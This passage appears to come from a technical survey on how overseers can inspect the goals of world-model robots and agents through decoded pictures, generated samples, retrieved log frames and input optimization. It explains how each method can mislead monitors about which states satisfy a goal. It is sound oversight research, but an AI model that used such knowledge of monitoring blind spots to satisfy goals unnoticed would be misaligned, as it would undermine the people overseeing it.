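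The reward doesn't compare pictures. It multiplies the agent's state s and the target state s* by the same matrix W and takes the cosine of the angle between the results:

r = cos(Ws, Ws*).

W is the first layer of the image decoder and also the first step in computing the reward, so anything it discards affects neither the picture nor the reward. If Ws points in the same direction as Ws* but is twice as long, the reward is at its maximum of 1, but the decoder's later layers receive different numbers for the two states and may produce different pictures.

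On tasks included in its training data, GenRL averaged 0.80 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1, and the next-best method averaged 0.70. GenRL did worse than some other methods on a few kitchen tasks with motionless goals, because the targets it inferred were often moving slightly.

Mazzaglia and colleagues also report that users still have to experiment with the wording of prompts. In Minecraft, the decoded targets showed the right kind of landscape but were blurry, and a larger model added only some detail. The researchers expect such targets to be good enough for "navigate to a beach" but perhaps not for "attack a zombie". In the kitchen, an arm told to open a cabinet might reach for it without opening it, probably because the training data had no examples of that cabinet being opened.

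### Decoders added after training

Many world models from 2025 and 2026, including the one in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, have no decoder during training. *UniJEPA* (2026) plans by adding up the squared distance to the goal embedding over all predicted steps, and argues that this takes far less computation than generating images.

Researchers who want pictures from such a model can train a decoder afterwards. *H-JEPA* froze the world model, encoded recorded frames and trained a new network to reproduce each frame from its embedding. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses a decoder to show the intermediate goals its planner generates, but not to plan. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), the navigation planner compares compact vectors, but the image decoder works from larger embeddings reconstructed from those vectors, so the picture is a further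 step away from the goal score.

A decoder of this kind uses regularities in its training frames to fill in whatever the embedding leaves out. It is usually trained to minimize the squared error of each pixel. If several training frames share an embedding, the output with the lowest average error is the pixel-by-pixel average of those frames.

The storeroom encoder outputs only the shelf number. If the robot stood equally often on all 100 squares in the training frames, the best decoder draws it at 1% strength on each square. The picture then shows the box on shelf 3 and a floor that looks empty, although every accepted state has a robot on the floor. If the robot stood on square 12 in 90% of the frames, the picture shows a nearly solid robot there. In both cases g = 3 and the goal accepts the same 200 states.

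To look for details that come from the decoder rather than from the goal embedding g, an overseer could train two decoders on frames recorded under different conditions and compare their pictures of g. Any difference must come from the decoders. A detail that appears in both pictures still might not come from g, because both sets of frames may share a pattern, such as the robot always facing the shelf.

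The accuracy of the picture also depends on how long the decoder has trained. Barbeau and colleagues trained decoders on the frozen embeddings of two other world models and tracked the decoded picture of a single held-out frame. The picture became more accurate as training went on, even though the embedding stayed the same. A poor picture may therefore mean only that the decoder needs more training.

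An accurate picture of a frame the decoder wasn't trained on is better evidence. If a cube's position varies at random and the decoder places it correctly in new frames, the embedding must contain information about that position. This doesn't apply to anything that is the same in every training frame, such as a fixed wall, because the decoder can learn to draw it without using the embedding.

Goals that don't come from a photograph are harder to check. A predicted or averaged goal may match no real frame, but the decoder still produces a picture. The overseer can encode that picture again and score it against g to check whether the goal accepts it. A high score gives the overseer only one accepted observation.

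The robot control system in *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates a series of intermediate states between the current camera view and the goal photograph. A decoder can turn these states into images, which preview a route to the goal. Because the policy learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximizing a goal score, the system has no built-in score that would define which states count as reaching the goal.

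### How useful the pictures are

Hafner and colleagues write that decoding provides "some transparency", which could help people investigate failures and might let a person or an automated monitor intervene. The maze and Crafter pictures support this. Decoding can also expose large mistakes. For example, if a user asks for shelf 3 and a reliable decoder draws shelf 7, the user has good reason to stop the robot.

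Watching the decoded goals in real time would be demanding. The maze robot takes 50 steps per second and gets a new goal every 8 steps, or more than six goals per second and 375 in a full run of 3,000 steps. An automated monitor could keep up more easily than a person.

The experiments on Director, GenRL and Barbeau and colleagues' agent mainly measured how well the agents performed their tasks. None tested whether viewers could use a decoded goal to predict which other states would score well. Hafner and colleagues describe Director's goals as "semantically meaningful", but this is their own reading of the pictures. The pictures may still be useful, but nobody has measured how often they mislead viewers about the rest of the accepted set.

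Barbeau and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to the goal score. They gave a version of their agent an instruction, predicted the embedding of the finished task, and checked which of about nine recorded states from the same scene was nearest. With the original instructions, the nearest state was always correct. With the most heavily reworded instructions, accuracy fell to 56.9%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The test didn't use decoded pictures or viewers, and it ranked a few known states without setting a threshold.

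### Goals as masks or distributions

Hafner and colleagues suggest changing the goal itself. In Director, a goal is a single point in the space of states. They propose adding a mask, which would let the manager specify only the parts of the state that currently matter. With a distance-based score, a mask could be a list of weights w:

score = −Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)².

If wᵢ = 0, the i-th number can take any value. Suppose a different storeroom encoder outputs the box's shelf and the robot's square, and the goal is (3, 12). With weights (1, 0), the goal is met whenever the box is on shelf 3, whichever square the robot is on. An overseer can see from the weights that the robot's square doesn't matter.

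This works because each number in the example has a clear meaning. Hafner and colleagues mention HSD-3, a 2021 system that applied masks to the positions of a robot's joints, which also have clear meanings. In a learned embedding, a single number may mix several features of the scene, so an overseer would learn little from a zero weight on the 517th number.

The weighted distance in RIG resembles a soft mask, and it performed worse than the plain distance. But its weights reflected how precisely the encoder represented an image rather than which parts of the goal mattered, so the result is only weak evidence about how masks chosen for a task would perform.

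A goal could also be a probability distribution over states. For the original storeroom task, the distribution could put all its probability on shelf 3 and spread it evenly over the robot's squares. GenRL came close to using goals of this kind. Its connector predicts a distribution for each target state, and Mazzaglia and colleagues first define the agent's objective as matching the states it visits to those distributions. But they found that the cosine reward made learning faster and more stable. For further stability, they also replaced each target distribution with its most likely state.

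An overseer could still draw several targets from the connector's distribution and decode each one to get a more varied set of pictures. But the reward compares the agent's state only with the most likely target, so a state that exactly matches one of the other pictures could get a low score.

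## Experiments that draw many images from one embedding

A deterministic decoder returns the same picture every time it receives the same vector. Director's goal decoder and the decoder that illustrates the predictions of *V-JEPA 2* both have this limit. A generator that takes random noise along with the embedding can return a new picture each time. For the storeroom goal g = 3, a good generator would put the box on shelf 3 in every picture but vary the robot's square.

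Researchers usually infer that qualities common to all the draws are in the embedding and that qualities that vary are not. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) states this rule explicitly. The rule is easier to check for qualities that vary. If two draws show the robot on different squares, anyone with the encoder can score both pictures, and if both score highly, both squares satisfy the goal. A quality that never varies may come from the embedding or from the generator's training pictures.

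### A diffusion model conditioned on an embedding

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, introduced a generator called RCDM, which several later projects reuse. It is a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise. In training, it receives a photograph x with random noise ε added, together with the embedding h of the clean photograph, and learns to predict the noise. In simplified form, training minimizes

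‖N(x + ε, h) − ε‖,

where N is the network's prediction. To draw a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, using h throughout. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

Their main encoder turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with a self-supervised method called Dino, which uses no labels. An embedding this detailed usually belongs to only one photograph in the collection, so the generator has to infer which details h does not determine from photographs with similar embeddings. The generated images differed clearly from the closest training photographs, which suggests that the generator had not just memorized them.

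Bordes and colleagues also tested whether the draws had the right embedding. They encoded each draw and ranked 50,000 photographs, including the original, by how close their embeddings were to the draw's. For self-supervised encoders, the original's mean rank was 1.00 (Dino and Barlow Twins), 1.01 (SwAV) and 1.16 (SimCLR). For an encoder trained on labels, it was 5.65. Their explanation is that training on labels gives all photographs of one class similar embeddings, so a small error can change which photograph is nearest.

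A draw with a rank of 1 may still not satisfy the goal. If the draw is at distance 2 from the original and the next-closest photograph is at distance 10, the original ranks first, but the draw still exceeds a goal's distance limit of 1. An overseer can avoid this problem by computing the goal score of every draw and discarding those below the threshold.

This check matters because generators can fail badly. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adapted a ready-made image generator to three networks trained on labels. When the generator received a network's full grid of features, 63% to 81% of its draws got the same top label from the network as the original photograph. When it received only the average over the grid, 18% to 23% did. The networks compute their labels from that average, so any draw that matched it exactly would have got the same label. Most of these draws therefore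 did not have the embedding they were supposed to illustrate. RCDM did much better with averaged features, which suggests that the generator caused the failures.

When the draws do match, they can show that a goal is much looser than its user intended. Bordes and colleagues trained an encoder for a single pass through its data, then drew images from its embedding of a parrot photograph. The images showed vehicles in similar colours. If a robot used this encoder and was given the parrot photograph as its goal, a vehicle in those colours could meet the goal.

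### Backbones and projectors

Many self-supervised encoders are trained with a backbone, which produces the 2,048 numbers, and a projector, a small network that turns those numbers into another vector. Training teaches the projector to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones. Engineers usually discard the projector afterwards and use the backbone.

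To test whether the backbone ignores the same alterations, Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph, embedded it and checked whether the draws changed too. With backbone embeddings, zooming in on the object made it larger in the draws, and a grey photograph gave grey draws. The draws also kept the background's colours and an animal's pose. Vertical shifts had no visible effect.

Images drawn from projector embeddings varied far more. They generally lost the background colours and no longer showed whether the photograph had been grey. Some showed a different class of object, though the object's scale still seemed to match. The difference between the two layers depended on the training method. For Barlow Twins, both layers gave similar images, except that the projector was less sensitive to colour.

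These findings rest on the researchers' own interpretation of a few sampled images per photograph. They are also supported by a separate measurement, in which simple classifiers were about 10 percentage points less accurate at identifying the object from projector embeddings than from backbone embeddings.

The same goal photograph can therefore set different goals in the two layers. If it shows the box on shelf 3, a goal set with its backbone embedding and a strict threshold might exclude the same scene under warmer lighting, while a goal set with its projector embedding might include the new lighting and perhaps a different kind of box. An overseer has to draw pictures from the layer where the agent computes its score, because pictures drawn from the backbone would make a projector goal look much more specific than it is.

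Robot planners also differ in how training shapes the space that holds the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* takes its embeddings from an existing, frozen image encoder. These embeddings, grids of 16 × 16 × 1,280 numbers, may keep many details irrelevant to the task, as a backbone's output may. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, the training objective acts directly on the embedding that the planner compares with the goal, as it does on a projector's output.

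The comparison with projectors is limited because this objective trains the encoder to predict the next embedding rather than to match altered copies. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that all the visual features in its embeddings affect the dynamics of the task. An encoder like this might drop the sign above the fire exit, which doesn't affect how anything moves, but keep the robot's square, which affects where the robot can go next.

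### Drawing from a neighbourhood

RCDM is meant to match one embedding exactly, but nearby embeddings also satisfy a goal with some tolerance. *Instance-Conditioned GAN* (Casanova, Careil and colleagues, 2021) introduced a generator, IC-GAN, that draws images from such a neighbourhood. It takes noise and an embedding as input, and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. For each ImageNet embedding, the real pictures come from its 50 nearest neighbours. When Bordes and colleagues gave both generators embeddings from the same encoder, IC-GAN's pictures were more varied than RCDM's and farther from the original embedding.

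In a crowded part of the embedding space, all 50 images in a neighbourhood might meet the goal's threshold, while in a sparse part only two or three might. To adapt the method to a particular goal, an engineer could use every recorded image that meets the threshold as a real example, rather than a fixed 50.

### Modelling what the encoder discards

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, put the discarded information in a vector of its own. They first trained an autoencoder to compress each image into a code c that holds enough to redraw it. They then trained an invertible network t, which can run exactly in reverse, to extract from c whatever the embedding z lacks:

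v = t(c | z) and c = t⁻¹(v | z).

Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution, so new values are easy to draw. To see what the embedding z does not determine, the researchers keep z fixed, draw several values of v, run the network in reverse for each, and decode each resulting code into an image. They can also keep v fixed and change z to see how the embedding affects the image.

They applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, drawing 250 pictures for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The pictures varied more at deeper layers, especially in the pose of the head. But glasses stayed visible at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet uses them to identify people. In a separate test, editing images to add or remove glasses moved their FaceNet embeddings a long way, which supports this interpretation. A robot using such an embedding to find someone might miss them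 if they had taken their glasses off.

### Samplers for video encoders and robots

Two predecessors of V-JEPA 2 used similar generators to turn predicted embeddings into images. This is useful for agents whose goals come from a prediction rather than a photograph. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the network predicted the embedding of a hidden part of a photograph. The generated images showed the right part in the right pose, such as the back of a bird, and reflected uncertainty about its exact position. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) did the same for hidden regions of video. Its generator was not given the surrounding picture, so where its images fitted the surroundings, the information had to come from the predicted embedding.

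In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), the images could vary because both the prediction and the decoding noise are random. The researchers drew five predictions and decoded them all with the same noise, so any differences between the images came from the predictions. An overseer could use this technique with an agent such as GenRL, which predicts a distribution over goals. Varying the goal with the noise fixed would show how the possible goals differ, and varying the noise with the goal fixed would show what a single goal leaves unspecified.

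In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion decoder for a robot that plans towards the embedding of a goal photograph. Given one photograph of the finished task, their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The robot plans without the decoder. The decoder also has to fill in three of every four video frames, because the world model predicts only every fourth.

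This decoder needs only two denoising steps. Zholus and colleagues think this is because their embeddings specify most of a scene's appearance, so nearly all the pictures that fit a given embedding look the same. If they are right, drawing a hundred images from one goal embedding would show little that the first image didn't.

The robot could still accept many other scenes, because its planner looks for the closest match it can reach. An overseer would have to vary the embedding as well as the noise to picture those scenes, keeping only vectors that score above the threshold. Some of these vectors may match no possible scene. When Bordes and colleagues added a little random noise to ImageNet embeddings, most of the resulting pictures looked realistic, but one showed a two-headed dog and another a cross between an elephant and a horse.

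### What the generator never draws

Encoding the draws shows whether they belong to the accepted set, but not whether they cover it. Bordes and colleagues describe RCDM as aiming for the overlap between two sets: the images with embedding h and the images that look natural. In practice, the generator knows which images look natural only from its training data. Write p(x) for how common image x is in that data. An ideal generator then draws an image x that has embedding g with probability

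P(x | g) = p(x) / Σ p(x′),

where the sum covers every image x′ with E(x′) = g.

The encoder outputs only the shelf number, so the goal g = 3 accepts all 100 images with the box on shelf 3, wherever the robot stands. Suppose that in every storeroom training image the robot stands on one of the four squares beside the box's shelf. For g = 3, the ideal generator then always draws the robot beside shelf 3, and every draw gets the best possible score. It never draws the other 96 images, including the one where the robot stands on square 88 and blocks the fire exit. An overseer who assumes that whatever stays the same across draws is in the embedding will wrongly conclude that the goal requires the robot to stand by the shelf.

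More draws from this generator would not help. Even if the robot stood on square 88 in 1 of every 10,000 training images with the box on shelf 3, 300 draws would have only a 3% chance of showing the robot there. The earlier sampling bound would cover only what the generator draws, not the whole accepted set.

Rombach and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. They wanted only images that were likely given their training data, which excluded unnatural images and images altered to fool a network. In a test of RCDM, Bordes and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog so that an encoder trained on labels would treat it as a different animal. The photograph still looked like a dog to a person, but the images drawn from its embedding showed a lion. A goal set to that embedding would accept the altered photograph, which matches it exactly, but an overseer looking at the draws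 would expect only lions. Draws restricted in this way can therefore miss a whole kind of accepted input, although a camera is unlikely to produce such finely tuned changes by chance.

Training the generator on unsuitable images can also make an embedding seem to contain less than it does. RCDM trained on ImageNet did poorly with embeddings of street scenes in which flat colours marked each type of object. After Bordes and colleagues retrained the generator on such images, leaving the encoder unchanged, the images it drew nearly matched the originals. They recommend training or adjusting the generator on the kind of images it will draw. For the storeroom, this means including images, perhaps made in a simulator, of the robot in places where it rarely stands.

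Coverage can be measured to some extent. Casanova and colleagues estimated how much of the variety in real photographs IC-GAN could reproduce, separately from how realistic its pictures were. An overseer could similarly hold back some recorded images that the goal accepts and check whether any generated images resemble them. *Reconstruction of Perceived Images from fMRI Patterns and Semantic Brain Exploration* (2022) searches for the noise that brings IC-GAN's output closest to a given photograph, a method that could test one image at a time. If the search finds no noise that puts the robot on square 88, the generator probably can't draw that state. But both tests need a picture of the missing state, and anyone who has one can compute its goal score directly.

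*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but get a similar response from the network, rather than relying on a generator to produce them by chance. When it maximized this difference in high-level features, it tended to find changes of viewpoint and several copies of the same object. If a goal embedding were also insensitive to these changes, the embedding of a photograph of one box on shelf 3 might also match a shelf with three boxes on it.

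## Nearest observations and the dataset they come from

Retrieval displays real observations instead of generated ones. The overseer needs a log, which is a stored collection of observations x₁, …, x_N, such as the robot's past camera frames. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on every frame and store the embeddings.
2. Compute the goal score of each frame, score(E(xᵢ), g).
3. Sort the frames by score.
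4. Display the top k frames with their scores.

An overseer usually encodes the log once per encoder, and each new goal then takes only N comparisons. Some agents require more computation. In *HIQL* (2023), the network that embeds a goal also takes the agent's current state as an input, so the overseer would have to encode the log again whenever that state changed.

Every result is a real observation that the agent's own score ranks highly, so no decoder can add invented details. A log can also hold measurements that the encoder never receives. If the storeroom log includes door sensor readings, the overseer may find that the door was open in some of the top-scoring moments and shut in others.

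Retrieval returns k frames even when nothing in the log fits the goal. If the box was never on shelf 3, the top results, which score −1, show it on shelf 2 or 4. An overseer who sees the images without their scores could easily mistake them for the goal.

### A log with a gap

Suppose that in the storeroom log, the box is on shelf 3 only when the robot stands on one of the five squares beside that shelf. The goal is still g = 3. The overseer sets k to 5 and gets one frame for each of the five squares. All five frames have the best possible score and show the robot beside shelf 3. From these frames, the overseer might infer that the goal is about where the robot should stand, although the goal can be met with the robot on any square.

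The five images cover 10 of the 200 accepted states, because the door could be open or shut in each. A larger k doesn't help, since the sixth frame either repeats one of the five squares or shows the box on another shelf. The dataset has no frames of the other accepted states, which also limits a generator trained on it.

The top five can cover even less if the log is a video, since they may be consecutive frames of a single moment. Showing only one frame from each recording reduces this repetition.

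### One neuron, several apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how convincing such a mistake can be. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The researchers embedded 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at the sentences that gave the highest values for a particular number, or neuron.

For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have formed a clear but misleading idea of what the neuron represents.

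The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether they were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

They also ranked sentences by their dot product with random vectors, which is how a goal score based on dot products would rank them. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets, even though the vectors were random. A clear pattern in five retrieved images is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is the goal.

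Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The top results from one dataset often come from a small cluster, so they resemble each other whatever the vector represents. Annotators also varied in how many patterns they saw, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per set.

Some directions had a more stable meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's value and counted common words in each band. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets.

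### The same problem with images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar effect in a network that classifies photographs of places. They labelled each neuron with the object that best matched the image areas where the neuron responded strongly. They did this with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, without changing the network.

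Of 123 neurons, 69 received very different labels from the two collections, according to the list in the appendix (the main text gives 60). Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so few of them had two meanings.

Dogs appear in 12% of images in the Pascal collection and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Bedroom photographs in Pascal tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training data, but few collections have the labels these methods need.

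### What changes when the score is a goal

Retrieval for a goal can mislead in the same way, because a goal score is also a function of an embedding and a log also covers only part of the embedding space. However, an overseer has two advantages.

Ranking frames by goal score requires no labels, so the overseer can use the agent's own training recordings. A distance-based score also limits how much the best results from different logs can differ, because two embeddings that are each within a distance r of g are at most 2r apart. With a dot product, embeddings that have the same score can be any distance apart. For example, if g = (1, 0), the embeddings (10, 0) and (10, 1000) both score 10, although they are 1,000 apart.

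The limit applies only to embeddings, though, so two frames from the storeroom can both match g exactly and still show the robot in different places. The limit is also loose when no frame lies close to g, which can happen when g is a prediction or an average. For example, two frames that are each at a distance of 10 from g can be 20 apart.

Goals also raise a difficulty that neurons do not, because the agent may act in situations that nobody has recorded. Suppose a worker puts the box on shelf 3 while the robot is parked on square 88, in front of the fire exit. The log contains nothing like this situation, but the goal is met, so the robot has no reason to move.

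### Retrieval in working agents

Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, used retrieval to inspect the goals of C-Slerp, an agent that steers simulated robots through mazes and builds towers of cubes. C-Slerp computes its intermediate goals directly as vectors. To locate these goals in a maze, the researchers encoded every position on a grid with 0.2-metre spacing and marked the position whose encoding was nearest to each goal vector. These positions lay along the route to the final destination.

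This works well because a goal for the four-legged robot in the maze is just two coordinates, so a grid can cover nearly all possible goals. An overseer could colour each grid position by its goal score and see which positions are accepted at any threshold. A goal for a tower of eight cubes has 24 coordinates, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 10²⁴ entries.

Retrieving the nearest camera images can show that an encoder matches the wrong features. *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (Lesort, Seurin and colleagues, 2017) compares encoders meant to represent the position of a simulated robot's hand. One encoder retrieved images with the same background colour and the robot's other, idle arm in the same position. A robot using that encoder could accept a scene as its goal when the background was right but its hand was in the wrong place.

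Another encoder's nearest images looked right, but a plot of all its embeddings showed states where the hand was pressing a button mixed in with states where it wasn't. Lesort and colleagues concluded that nearest neighbours are not enough to judge an encoder.

In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur in six datasets of real robot video. For each of 8,000 frames per dataset, they retrieved the most similar frame from a different recording. They counted the retrieved frame as correct if its robot hand position was among the 1% closest to that in the original frame and the gripper, where the dataset recorded it, was in the same open or closed state.

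With DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, between 9.0% and 54.0% of results were correct, depending on the dataset. The position test was relative, so some frames in the log always met it, and a missing hand position can't explain the low figures. If a robot's goal score used these features, the mismatched frames would correctly indicate that the score often ranks the wrong arm position first.

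Minecraft agents offer less direct evidence. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that takes goals as embeddings of text or video, and measures how close the agent's episodes came to each of 11 video goals. An episode usually came closest to the goal the agent had been given, but the results mixed up the digging goal with the dirt goal, and the swimming goal with the underwater goal. The distances alone don't show whether the goal embeddings or the agent's behaviour caused the confusion. *GROOT* (2023), which describes another Minecraft agent, plots 1,000 video clips per category on a map of the agent's goal space. Similar clips cluster together, but the map doesn't rank them against any one goal.

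### Which frames to show

The ranking should use the agent's own encoder, because a different encoder would show which states satisfy a different goal. It should also use the agent's own scoring formula. The planner in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), for example, uses straight-line distance only for embeddings that are close together, and otherwise finds the shortest path through a network of recorded observations. Ranking frames by straight-line distance could therefore put them in a different order from the planner's. In this design, changing the recorded observations can change which states satisfy the goal, as well as which ones the overseer sees.

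The top results show which observations match the goal best, but not how poor a match still counts. In the storeroom, the top five frames all show shelf 3. With a threshold of −1, the frames just above the threshold show shelves 2 and 4, and the frames just below it show shelves 1 and 5.

Some robots use a threshold that an overseer can inspect. In *Universal Visual Decomposer* (2023), the robot moves on to its next intermediate goal once the distance to the current one falls below a set value. Frames whose distance is just below that value show the worst match that the robot treats as finished. For a planner with no threshold, such as the one in V-JEPA 2, the overseer can look at frames from several score levels and note where they stop being acceptable.

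Researchers who label features inside language models already use similar spreads of examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports earlier evidence that using more than the top 5 to 10 examples adds little, and describes a method that instead draws 15 at random from the top 1,000. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 10 top examples plus 5 from each quarter of the feature's active range.

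An overseer who draws accepted frames at random can use the earlier sampling bound, but the bound covers only the frames in the log. In the log with the gap, every frame drawn would show the robot beside the shelf.

Low-scoring examples also help. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave an AI model example images for a feature of an image encoder and asked which of two new, similar images would activate the feature more. With only top-scoring examples, the model was right 66.3% of the time on one set of bird photographs. Adding low-scoring examples raised this to 73.0%. It also improved accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

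Gu and colleagues point out that low-scoring examples still can't separate properties that occur together. Suppose the storeroom log has low-scoring frames with the robot beside shelf 3 and the box on shelf 7. From these frames, we can tell that the robot's position isn't enough to meet the goal, but the goal could still require both the box on shelf 3 and the robot beside it. Only a frame with the box on shelf 3 and the robot elsewhere can rule this out, and the log has none.

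An overseer who thinks of that case can still score a picture of it directly. The inspection tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this kind of test easy for text. It shows the highest-scoring examples and lets users enter their own text to see how the feature responds.

### Better logs and what they cost

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. A second storeroom log might come from a period when workers moved boxes while the robot was parked by the door. Its top frames would show the box on shelf 3 and the robot far away, and they would also have the best possible score. Together, the two logs would prove that the goal doesn't require the robot to stand by the shelf. If the logs agreed, they would prove less, as with two decoders, because both could be missing the same states.

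A robot can also fill gaps in the dataset by exploring. *ALAN* (2023) describes a robot that explores play kitchens and records what happens. When a person supplies a goal image, the robot finds the closest matches in these recordings and uses them to choose its actions, so an overseer who looks at the matches also gets some idea of what the robot will try to do.

If exploration put the storeroom robot and the box in random places, a log of 3,000 frames would have a 95% chance of including one with the box on shelf 3 and the robot on square 88. But about 300 frames would show the box on shelf 3, all with the same score. If someone chose five of those at random, there would be about a 95% chance that none showed the robot on square 88, so a better log helps only if someone examines many more frames.

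Software could do some of that work. In *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) retrieved training examples relevant to a new robot task and had an AI model compare them with the task. They had to retrieve 5% to 10% of the dataset to find 80% to 90% of the relevant examples. In a log of a million frames, that would be at least 50,000 frames. For one family of tasks, the AI model was 92.5% accurate at classifying how the new task differed from the training data, but it did worse when the visual differences were subtle.

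Exploration also takes robot time and can be dangerous. For example, the robot has to block the fire exit to photograph itself doing so. A simulator avoids this risk, but the encoder may embed a rendered image differently from a real photograph of the same scene.

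## Optimizing an input until it matches the goal

Retrieval can only display what somebody has recorded. Optimization needs no log, because a program makes its own image and keeps changing it until it fits the goal. The overseer needs a copy of the encoder and a way to compute the gradient of the goal score, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each pixel. The program works as follows:

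1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the goal score f with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the score.
4. Go back to step 2 until the score stops rising.

Each round replaces x with x + η ∂f(x)/∂x, where η is a small step size, while the encoder stays fixed. Researchers call this activation maximization and mostly use it for feature visualization, where f is one unit's response. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search generally finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A much better match may exist elsewhere.

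The same search works when f compares a whole vector with a target. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimizes images for the cosine similarity between a network's activations and a chosen vector. An overseer would need the same calculation for a goal score based on cosine similarity. Maximizing the similarity alone often filled the images with fine, meaningless patterns, so practical versions of the method also steer the search towards natural-looking images.

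### Inverting CLIP

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. An agent that uses CLIP can therefore take a sentence as its goal. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for images that match a sentence p. In effect, they maximized

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α·TV(x) − β·‖x‖₁.

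The text encoder T turns the sentence p into a vector, T(p), which serves as the goal embedding g. V is the image encoder, and cos is the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors.

A(x) is a copy of the image that the program has randomly rotated, shifted, resized and recoloured, sometimes with added noise. The program makes a batch of these copies at every step, and all of them have to match the sentence. A picture of a bird still shows a bird after a slight rotation, but a finely tuned pattern of pixels may no longer match the sentence.

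The other two terms are penalties. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noise and low for smooth images. The L1 norm, ‖x‖₁, adds up the absolute pixel values and discourages extreme ones. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts. Kazemi and colleagues started with an image of 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged it twice to reach 224 × 224, and took 3,400 steps in all.

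Many of the results were easy to recognize, and some revealed mistakes. The sentence "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats a sentence more like a set of separate words than a coherent statement. A robot told to put the small box on the large crate might accept the large box on the small crate. An overseer who suspects this can check by scoring a picture of each arrangement.

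Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for "A successful student in university", each from different starting noise, and a second CLIP model classified 98% of them as showing a man. The optimizer might drift towards men whenever it starts from noise, even if a photograph of a female student would score just as well. The 100 images are not random draws from the accepted set, so they don't show that the sentence excludes women or what share of the set depicts men. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that CLIP's behavior when generating images may not appear in its normal use.

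A safety filter flagged the images optimized to match "A beautiful landscape" as sexually explicit in three separate runs. Kazemi and colleagues found that the words with embeddings closest to the sentence's embedding were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "peaceful", while those closest to the optimized image's embedding included explicit words. An overseer who had checked only the words near the goal embedding would have had no warning of the explicit content.

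### Why noise can match a goal

If the program maximizes only the goal score, it usually produces an image that looks like noise but can score as well as a real photograph. One reason is that an image contains far more numbers than its embedding. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used versions of CLIP that reduce 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) to 512 numbers.

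Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for how much freedom this leaves. Their networks process graphs, meaning points joined by links, but the formula comes from general linear algebra. Near a given input, the set of inputs with almost the same output has dimension

d − r,

where d is the number of input values and r is the number of independent ways in which the output responds to small changes. For CLIP, r can be at most 512. At least 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 independent directions therefore remain in which a very small change to the image leaves the embedding almost unchanged.

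This explains why so many images share an embedding, but not why the optimizer ends up with noise. Suppose an encoder's output is a weighted sum of all 150,528 pixel values, and the weights are 0.001 and −0.001 in equal numbers, scattered over the image. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction its weight favours raises the output by

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5.

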